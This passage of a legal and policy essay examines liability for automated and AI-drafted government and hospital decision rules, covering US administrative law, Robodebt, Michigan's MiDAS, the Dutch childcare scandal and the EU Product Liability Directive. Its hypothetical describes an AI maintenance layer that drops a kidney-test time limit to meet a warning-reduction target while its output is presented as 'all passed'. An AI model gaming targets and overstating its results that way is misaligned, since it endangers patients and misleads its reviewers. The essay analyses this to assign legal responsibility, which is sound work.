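This distinction is useful for decision rules, many of which cover thousands of similar cases. A tax agency could take a drafted rule for choosing which returns to audit and test it on returns its staff had already audited. The test would have the weaknesses of any replay of past cases, but it would produce evidence that a court can examine. An agency proposing a limit on how many hours a pilot may fly would have much less to test against, and a fluent justification from Gemini would not make up for that.

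Coglianese also describes how DOGE staff asked a language model which Veterans Administration contracts were not "directly supporting patient care", and treated the ones it flagged as candidates for cancellation. These apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone run it and act on its output.

### How much of the reasoning people must do

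Jones and Ünel find no general ban on AI drafting in the APA. Agencies already use computer models to inform their standards and hire contractors to read and summarise comments. They argue that the APA requires the final rule to rest on evidence, respond to significant comments and come with a coherent explanation. A court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the published rule meets these requirements, and will strike down a rule that ignores key evidence whether a person or an AI wrote it. They warn, however, that a judge who already distrusts the agency's explanation may be swayed by learning that AI wrote it. They therefore advise agencies to choose among several standards proposed by the model, and to let the public comment on which model they used and how.

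Ascher and Lewis think the law can plausibly be read to require more. They imagine an agency that lets a language model choose the policy, write the justification and rebut the comments while a person only approves the results. In their view, this agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the output, since courts have long demanded that kind of explanation for mathematical models. It would also have to deliberate, because the APA allows a rule only after the agency has considered the relevant material. And it could not rely on badly skewed summaries of the comments, which a language model might produce.

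They also raise the rule that an official must not have an "unalterably closed mind". As far as they know, no challenger has ever proved that an official had one. But they suggest that the wording of a prompt could leave an AI system unable to question its own premises.

Like Coglianese, Ascher and Lewis rely on an older appeal court statement that ultimate responsibility for policy must stay with "the agency rather than the computer". They differ mainly on what proves that the agency kept that responsibility. Coglianese emphasises validation and analysis. Ascher and Lewis add that people must actually have thought about the problem, which a 12-minute review would not show.

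Dooling would go further and forbid officials to outsource their reasons at all, whether to a contractor, a lobbyist or a machine. Dooling argues that writing out reasons exposes problems with them. Judges, for example, sometimes find that a conclusion they favoured "won't write" when they try to explain it. An official who edits someone else's draft can easily accept its framing and miss those problems. Dooling would let an agency's staff write a regulation together, rather than expect the cabinet secretary to write it, but would not accept a "human in the loop" who corrects a machine's preamble.

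Under Rule 27, for example, an official who had to explain in writing why a normal kidney test justifies hiding the warning would probably start with the fact that healthy kidneys clear the drug. The official would then have to connect the last test to the patient's condition today, and would find it hard to overlook that the rule doesn't limit how old the test can be. A language model could write the same explanation smoothly, and a tired reviewer would approve it without noticing the missing limit.

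One objection to Dooling's standard is that it would also condemn much of what agencies already do with contractors. Another is that courts could rarely enforce it, because a finished preamble does not show who wrote it and judges are usually reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision. Jones and Ünel's account is probably the best prediction of what courts will do with an ordinary regulation. Dooling gives agencies better advice on avoiding the mistake, particularly when it is an omission.

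Courts are more likely to look beyond the text when there are signs that the stated reasons are not the real ones. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. Language models make contrived reasons easy to produce, because an official can decide first and then ask the model for a justification. In the NEH case, McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have produced rationales because the repeated requests implied that Fox wanted them. A dated record showing that the analysis came before the decision would help an agency answer the suspicion that its reasons were contrived.

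In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign newly hired teachers to posts, sometimes far from home. The court accepted such automated decisions in principle. But it treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule, which the teachers had to be able to understand and judges had to be able to review, and it found for the teachers because nobody could tell how the algorithm had reached its results. The court also assumed that people construct such a rule and the machine only applies it. A readable rule from a maintenance layer would meet the demand for clarity more easily than the teachers' algorithm did, but it would not fit that assumption.

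### What annulment leaves undone

A court that annuls a rule stops the government from applying it but does not compensate anyone for harm the rule has already caused. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending the grants again on the same grounds, but specified that the order did not require immediate payment. None of the plaintiffs had asked for damages, and McMahon awarded none.

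The grant holders' losses were practical as well as legal. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow in Chicago, lost a fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the NEH and, according to the complaint, had turned down other major work to take it. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor in Pennsylvania, alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job for a grant that the government ended before it began.

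A recipient may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims to enforce a right to payment under a grant agreement. That court can award money but cannot decide the First Amendment claim or grant the kind of injunction that McMahon did. A federal appeals court made the same distinction in August 2026, when it blocked the administration's mass freeze of Biden-era environmental and infrastructure grants but said it could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

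Annulment can also come late or have limited effect. Courts sometimes leave a defective regulation in force while the agency repairs its explanation. If a court annulled a national version of Rule 27, hospitals could turn the warning back on for future patients, but the patient who had already received the overdose would need a separate claim for compensation, against the state or against someone else who helped put the rule into use.

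## Who answered for harmful automated rules in government

Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands each used an automated rule to demand money from people who owed little or nothing, and each has had to compensate thousands of them. People chose the rules that the computers applied, so these cases do not settle how a court would treat a rule drafted by an AI system. They are still the best evidence of who pays, and who loses a job, when a government's rule harms many people.

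### Robodebt

Australia pays many social security benefits by the fortnight, and recipients get less for a fortnight in which they earn wages. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services checked recipients' reported earnings against income figures from the tax office. It spread a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated any excess over the reported earnings as a sign of a possible overpayment.

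Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

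The department invited people to disprove such figures. If they couldn't, perhaps because the payslips were years old, the department demanded the money and could take it from later benefits or tax refunds. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

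In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The law required the government to look at actual fortnightly earnings. In February 2015, a paper to ministers warned that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it. By March, the proposal prepared for a cabinet committee no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The committee approved it on 25 March.

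The government missed several later chances to stop the scheme. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reviewed the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful after officials had given a misleading account of the legal advice. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The government abandoned averaging two months later.

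The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, found that the scheme was flawed from the outset and that its "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by early 2017. It made 57 recommendations, including that government departments let independent experts check the business rules behind automated decisions, and that the two departments record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft.

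### Two settlements five years apart

Robodebt's victims began a class action in 2019, and the government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. Justice Murphy approved a first settlement in June 2021. The government paid about A$112 million on top of refunding what it had collected, without admitting liability. Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that, between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". The law firm Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved* reports that he also doubted the government owed benefit recipients the duty of care needed for a negligence claim.

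The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office. An official commits this wrong by exceeding their powers, knowing or not caring that the act is unlawful and likely to harm someone. The claim named five senior officials as wrongdoers. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs.

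Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved the Robodebt settlement in June 2026. He wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that misfeasance is hard to prove because it depends on what individual officials knew. But he thought making the government liable for the officials' actions would have been "smooth sailing", since they were employees doing their jobs. None of the five officials had to contribute to the settlement because only the government was a defendant.

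The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement and that the robodebt scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. Ministers had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

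### What happened to the Australian officials

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Campbell's failures included not ensuring that the department obtained legal advice in 2017. Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019 and had been too slow to stop averaging after the Solicitor-General's advice. According to Information Age, Leon replied that a government that "did not welcome frank and fearless advice" had ended her job.

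The Public Service Commission could not punish either of them because both had left. Campbell had resigned from a later government post in July 2023, soon after the Royal Commission reported. For the four people still employed, the recommended penalties included reprimands, fines and demotions. One of the four retired before receiving a penalty.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate and then reversed that decision. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging when he knew it would. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. Both had retired. The anti-corruption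 commission referred neither to prosecutors, because their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The investigation cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corruption. It accepted that two of the staff who developed the rule honestly believed it was lawful, because the department had long used averaging as a last resort when checking cases by hand. It blamed their branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior official.

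The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier legal warning and did not ask why it had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that this was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, that ministers worked from summaries in meetings lasting four to six hours, and that they had to trust what their departments certified. This is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but a less convincing one against the charge that he failed in his duty as a minister, because he had signed the paper containing the warning only five weeks earlier. His workload explains why he might have missed the change, but it also means that nobody with the power to refuse the rule was properly checking it.

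### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of fraud. Its $47 million computer system, MiDAS, compared the earnings claimants reported with employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS sometimes spread them evenly across the weeks. Someone who had worked for only part of a quarter could then appear to have concealed income while unemployed.

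MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, it issued a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times their value, so $5,000 in benefits could become a debt of $25,000. The state collected by seizing wages and tax refunds. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023) dates these automatic findings from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015.

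Michigan later acknowledged that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the cases that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A larger state review in August 2017 found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fully automatic findings and 44% of about 22,600 findings that involved an employee. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the employees gave claimants weak protection.

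US states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court unless they agree to be sued, so in 2015 the claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* sued in Michigan's own courts. They argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, in breach of the state constitution. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could claim damages from the state for such a breach. Two months later, the Legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement.

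A judge gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money, and Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* quotes a lawyer as saying that all of them would receive more than they had lost. But the agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Much of the difference comes from a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court that claimants had to give notice within six months of losing their money, which left many people with no claim for damages. A separate federal lawsuit, settled in 2017, led the state to reverse many other fraud findings and refund what it had taken.

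Another group of claimants sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. US officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known of it. In 2019, a federal appeals court let the case against the officials continue because the right to notice and a hearing was clearly established. In 2023, after both sides had gathered evidence, the same court ruled for the officials. No court appears to have ordered any of the contractors to pay damages.

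Michigan never held an inquiry comparable to Australia's. The agency and its contractors designed the system's logic, and the agency's managers chose to let it issue findings without human review, but it is unclear from the public record who proposed or approved spreading the wages. The surviving case files were enough to show that the findings were wrong. The state moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017, and no official appears to have paid anything personally. Replacing MiDAS was due to cost the state $78 million, nearly four times the settlement.

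### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came from a harsh repayment rule combined with a computer model that helped choose whom to investigate. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and the parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €12,000 but could document only €1,400 of a €1,500 share might have to repay all €12,000.

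From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for the risk of error and sent the riskiest to staff for checking. For part of that time, it used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Parents whose applications scored highly were more likely to face an investigation, and the repayment rule then turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

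Responsibility for the repayment rule was widely shared. Parliament had passed the underlying law, the tax authority read it as requiring all-or-nothing repayment, and ministers wanted a hard line on fraud. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019. As in Australia, an internal warning had no effect. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Parliament did not see her memo until 2020. Parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages.

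Menno Snel, the Dutch junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry reported that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole government resigned on 15 January 2021. The political consequences were limited, though, because Rutte's party won the election two months later and he formed the next government.

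The state offered each affected parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and the state recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. It initially set aside about €500 million, but by 2024 the expected cost had grown more than tenfold. Parents who claimed larger losses waited years for an assessment. Palmen joined the government in December 2024 as the junior minister in charge of compensation.

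The Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors for possible discrimination and extortion by officials. In January 2021, the prosecutors declined to investigate, partly because Dutch law gives bodies of the central state immunity from criminal charges. They also found no grounds to pursue individual officials. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

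### Who paid and who was punished

Taxpayers bore the cost in all three cases. Immunity partly explains this in Michigan and the Netherlands, but not in Australia, where people can sue the national government much as they would a company. The victims there had little reason to pursue officials, who could never have paid A$475 million.

The few personal sanctions in Australia were mostly for what people did after someone had thought of the rule, such as hiding its faults or ignoring warnings. The Public Service Commissioner wrote that "No one has breached the Code because they had an idea". The distinction is sensible, since officials who feared punishment for every bad proposal would stop making proposals. But it also largely protects people who devise a rule without ever asking whether it is lawful.

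The Dutch government's resignation is the main exception, because ministers gave up office for a collective failure without proof of what each of them knew. Even there, the consequence was political rather than legal.

Documents greatly affected the outcome where a court or inquiry could obtain them. Robodebt's second settlement paid more than four times as much as the first, mainly because of new evidence about what officials had known. Michigan's claimants had strong evidence of error, but a six-month deadline excluded most of them.

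### What changes when an AI system writes the rule

If a maintenance layer had proposed income averaging and a busy official had approved it, the debts would have been just as unlawful. The government would still have had to refund what people had paid, because the duty to refund does not depend on who wrote the rule or what they knew.

The misfeasance claim would have been much weaker at the start, because it rested on what particular officials knew, and an official who approved an unfamiliar rule in good faith might not have known it was faulty. The same would be true of the hospital committee if a public hospital had adopted Rule 27, since nobody on the committee noticed the missing time limit. Authorship would matter less once complaints arrived. Beach thought the misfeasance case was stronger from 2017 onwards, when officials kept Robodebt going despite its known problems, and that would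 be true no matter where the rule came from.

The evidence would also be different. Investigators could reconstruct Robodebt because lawyers and managers in different departments had written to one another about the proposal. An AI system can draft and test a rule without any such correspondence, and officials far below cabinet level might approve dozens of rules at a time. Fewer people would have the chance to object, and investigators would have fewer written objections to examine. Logs of the system's instructions, rejected drafts and test results could replace some of this evidence, provided the agency kept them and an injured person could obtain them.

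## When a decision rule counts as a defective product

Robodebt's victims won their larger settlement with evidence of what officials had known. Product liability depends instead on whether a product was safe enough, so an injured person can win without showing that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", in May 2026 because it would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive.

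Suppose the hospital group is German, a separate company supplied its dose-warning software, and the committee approves Rule 27 in 2027. The patient would first have to identify a product and somebody who counts as its manufacturer, then prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury.

### Whether Rule 27 is software or information

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a hospital's own machines or in the cloud, but information is not. Recital 13 gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. (Recitals guide the interpretation of a directive, but only its articles are binding.) According to slides by BVMed (2026), a German trade association for medical technology, Germany's bill contains the same exclusion. Rule 27 could count as either software or information, because it is a sentence that people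 can read and also an instruction that a computer carries out.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case under the old directive about harmful advice in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung*. A column on home remedies advised readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If the hospital group had printed Rule 27 in a handbook for doctors, a court would probably treat it the same way.

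But nobody on the ward read Rule 27. It caused harm when the dose-warning software ran it, and Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Even a court that regarded the rule's 19 words as information could find that the software became defective once it ran them. The definition of a component supports this, since it covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" integrated into a product, so a component doesn't have to be a product itself.

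The Directive does not settle whether a list of recommended rules counts as a product when a company sells only the list and hospital staff enter the rules into their own software. The company could argue that it published medical advice, as the newspaper did. The patient could reply that a list written in a format for a machine to run has no use except to be run by one.

### Who manufactured it

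The company that supplied the dose-warning software and the vendor of the maintenance layer are both manufacturers. The hospital group is their customer, but it may also be a manufacturer, because the definition in Article 4(10) includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured" or who develops a product for their own use. The group set the goals for the new rules, had a system draft them and approved the results, which comes close to having them designed.

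Organisations may be liable for tools they build only for their own use, which many may not expect. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, correctly says that desktop tools built for one's own use never reach the market. But the Directive also covers products that are put into service, which means first used in the course of a commercial activity without having been placed on the market before. The guide also reasons that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer. That is probably right, because the adviser only uses someone else's product.

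The public owner of two Danish hospitals made a similar argument in *Veedfald* (2001). One hospital had flushed a donated kidney with a fluid made by the other, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The owner argued that the fluid had never left its control and that its hospitals were not businesses. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments under the old directive. The new directive's recitals likewise treat products made for a publicly funded service as having an economic character.

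The group's better argument is that it put nothing new into service. The dose-warning software was already on the market, and the group only changed its settings. Whether this works depends on how a court classifies the revised rules, as a separate product or as a modification of the old one.

### Changing someone else's product

Under Article 8(2), whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for what is "substantial", that threshold applies. Safety law probably matters here, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that software which checks a patient's own data for excessive doses is a medical device. If safety law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial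 risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

Rule 27 increased the risk for patients with failing kidneys. It is less clear whether the supplier foresaw the change. Hospitals routinely adjust their alerts, so the supplier's risk assessment probably allowed for some customisation, but perhaps not for an AI system that writes 40 changes to remove 30% of all warnings. Oddly, the more thoroughly the supplier anticipated such changes, the easier it is for the group to deny that it became a manufacturer.

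A substantial modification also affects which law applies. According to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*, products that reached the German market by 8 December 2026 stay under the old act. Under Recital 40, however, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied at the time of the change, even if the change comes from an AI system's continuous learning. Dose-warning software from 2024 could therefore come under the new law on the day the committee's 40 changes took effect.

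The supplier's own position depends on "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes a change or adds a component itself, if it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so, or if it can supply updates. Recital 18 adds that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible. A supplier whose software can import rules from elsewhere has therefore not consented to Rule 27 on that ground alone, but one that markets the maintenance layer as part of its own product probably has.

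Almost every software company can supply updates, so the patient could argue that the supplier controlled everything on the hospital's system, including Rule 27. Recital 50 suggests a narrower reading, because it ties control over later software to supplying or authorising that software. The narrower reading seems fairer to a supplier that can repair its own code but cannot see the hospital's rules. But it may leave a gap. If the supplier did not control the change and the change was not substantial, the patient would have to show that the group's rules were a separate product, or else claim against the vendor.

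### Whether the software was defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Recital 30, the standard is the expectations of the public at large, so the committee's satisfaction with the replay of 3,000 cases does not decide the matter. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must also consider any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and software that warns of overdoses is similar.

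Nobody can expect such software to catch every overdose, and removing needless warnings also serves safety, since doctors ignore most of them. The patient's best argument would be that the earlier version of the software would have shown the warning. The date of the last kidney test was presumably in the records, and a few more words in Rule 27 would have made the software check it. If the hospital group added a time limit after the accident, Article 7(3) would prevent a court from finding the version without it defective for that reason alone.

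Under Article 7(2)(c), a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after launch. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should be liable for any resulting harm. This largely resolves the compensation problem in Matthias's example of the lift that changed its own settings. The lift's maker could no longer avoid liability by pointing out that it had not chosen those settings, although the injured person would still have to prove a defect. Rule 27 does not learn, but the maintenance layer keeps giving the hospital's software new rules, so the same reasoning would apply to the vendor.

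The maintenance layer itself would be harder to prove defective. It produces drafts for people to review, and one bad draft in 40 may be within what users should expect. The patient would want evidence that it regularly drops safety conditions when the tests do not check for them. A manual telling customers to read every rule would not necessarily protect the vendor, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The same recital counts predictable lapses of concentration as part of foreseeable use. A vendor that presents 40 changes as "all passed" can foresee that some committees will approve them in 20 minutes.

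### Whether acceptance criteria are instructions

Under Article 8(1)(b), the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. If the hospital group counts as the manufacturer of the revised dose-warning software, the vendor may be the maker of a component in it. The vendor could then escape liability under the component maker's defence in Article 11(1)(f) by proving that the revised software's defectiveness is attributable to the design of that software or to instructions the hospital group gave the vendor.

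The vendor would point to the committee's acceptance criteria. Suppose the software used to show 10,000 warnings a month, so the target required 3,000 fewer. The 40 changes remove 3,050 warnings, 400 of them through Rule 27. With a 48-hour limit on the kidney test, Rule 27 would remove only 200, the total would fall to 2,850, and the batch would miss the target by 150. The vendor could say that it left out the limit to meet the group's own target.

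One weakness in this defence is that the article refers to instructions from one manufacturer to another. The committee may have typed its criteria into a program that the vendor had finished months earlier, and the vendor's staff may never have seen them. Such criteria look more like a user's settings than an order to a parts maker. The defence would be stronger if the vendor's engineers had configured the maintenance layer to the group's specification.

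The defence is also weak because the criteria specified a result and let the vendor's system choose how to achieve it. Nobody instructed the system to ignore the age of a test. In the example, it could have looked for 150 other warnings to remove, or reported that 28.5% was the most it could safely achieve. The better reading is probably that a defect is attributable to instructions when they leave no reasonable safe way to comply, or when the manufacturer insists on them after the component maker has objected. No court has yet had the chance to decide this. The defence is available only to component makers, so it would not help the vendor if the patient showed that the maintenance layer was a defective product in its own right and caused the injury.

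The model developer is in a similar position one step further up the supply chain, because its model is a component of the maintenance layer. The patient would first have to show that the model was defective, which is difficult when a general-purpose model writes a plausible but incomplete rule. The developer could then blame the vendor's design, such as a prompt that rewarded drafts for removing more warnings. The Directive exempts a developer that supplies a free and open-source model outside any commercial activity, but the vendor who built that model into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

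### Updates and shared liability

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's launch. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that sends a hospital new drafts every month therefore cannot rely on the system having been safe when the hospital bought it.

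The manufacturer also loses the defence if it failed to supply an update necessary for safety. If the vendor had seen the same missing time limit at another hospital and could have corrected it remotely, its failure to do so could count against it. Recital 51 discusses such failures mainly in terms of cybersecurity, but the article refers to safety in general.

A manufacturer can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence would fail here, because doctors have long known that a kidney can deteriorate soon after a normal test. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it would not matter that the vendor employed no kidney specialist.

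If several companies are liable for the same injury, Article 12 lets the patient recover the full amount from any of them. If the damages are €600,000 and the vendor and the hospital group are both liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from the vendor, which can then seek a contribution from the group under national law. If the vendor is bankrupt, the group pays everything. A clause capping the vendor's liability may affect how the two companies divide the damages, but under Article 15 it cannot reduce what the patient receives.

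Under Article 13, a liable company cannot reduce the damages it owes on the ground that somebody else also contributed to the harm. The vendor could not pay the patient less because the doctor did not check the date of the kidney test. Damages can be reduced only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible. A&O Shearman notes that failing to install a safety update may count as the injured person's fault under the German law. This could matter to the owner of a smart heating system, but a hospital patient does not install updates.

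### Why missing records are costly

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence the defendant holds. The defendant may have to compile it into a new document and explain it in terms a layperson can follow. In this case, the patient would ask for the acceptance criteria, the replay results, the age of the kidney tests in the 3,000 cases and any earlier drafts of Rule 27.

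Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Under recital 46, such breaches include lacking the means to keep legally required logs, such as those the AI Act requires for some systems. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but will have little evidence for doing so if it kept no records.

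A company that kept no records would lose most of its defences, because it has to prove those itself. A vendor cannot show that the group's instructions caused the defect if it has no record of them, and a supplier needs a dated history of changes to show that a rule arrived after launch. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the company could still say that it had nothing to disclose, and that argument might defeat the presumption where no law required the records.

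Under Article 10(4), a court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely. Rule 27 is readable enough that a pharmacist can explain in a minute what is wrong with it, so the defendant will say that proving a defect in the dose-warning software is not excessively difficult. Proving that the model or the maintenance layer was defective is much harder, so the presumption could help the patient a great deal there.

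Causation is also a problem, because doctors accept fewer than 10% of alerts and might have ignored the missing one too. Article 10(3) lets the court presume a causal link if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, such as an overdose when a dose warning was missing. The defendant could try to rebut this presumption with figures on how often doctors had ignored the same warning. Those figures would have to cover patients whose kidneys were actually failing, since the general rate is weak evidence of how doctors respond to a justified warning.

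### Losses the Directive does not cover

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so the hospital group could not use it to recover its own losses from the vendor. The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Recital 24 excludes claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

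This excludes many of the harms that decision rules cause. If a rule wrongly refuses someone a loan, a job or a benefit, that person has no claim for the refusal alone. Nick van Terheyden, the patient with the $350 bill from Cigna's PxDx system, would not have had a claim for the bill either. A patient who went without treatment because of a refusal and became seriously ill could have a claim, because illness is a personal injury.

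Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised. If an insurer's rule wrongly identifies someone as a fraudster and they develop severe depression as a result, they might have a claim for the illness and the earnings lost to it. The Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal would have faced another obstacle, because a tax authority collecting debts is probably not engaged in a commercial activity.

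An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's launch or latest substantial modification, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The three-year period could start late for a patient like the one in the example, who may not learn for years that a warning was missing.

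### Which countries are ready

The Directive does not apply directly between private parties, so each of the 27 member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. By about August, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

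Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria published a draft in late October but had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private company. But the courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay.

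National laws may also differ. Finland intends to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have both proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulties, although Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that Finland would let courts decide how a defendant presents existing evidence but not order new documents. Denmark would let courts order new ones. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to decide when a software fault justifies compensation.

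### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made claims for carelessness under national law easier to prove when an AI system was involved, without creating a new kind of liability. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

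The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal most hurt people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The proposal covered any damage that national law already recognised, which could include a discriminatory refusal of a job or, in some countries, purely financial loss. It could have helped companies as well as individuals.

It might have done little for anyone harmed by a rule that people had approved. One recital excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person caused the damage by acting on it, because the claimant could trace the harm to that person. The hospital group could have argued that the maintenance layer only advised the committee. The patient would have replied that the rule later suppressed the warning automatically, without a further human decision.

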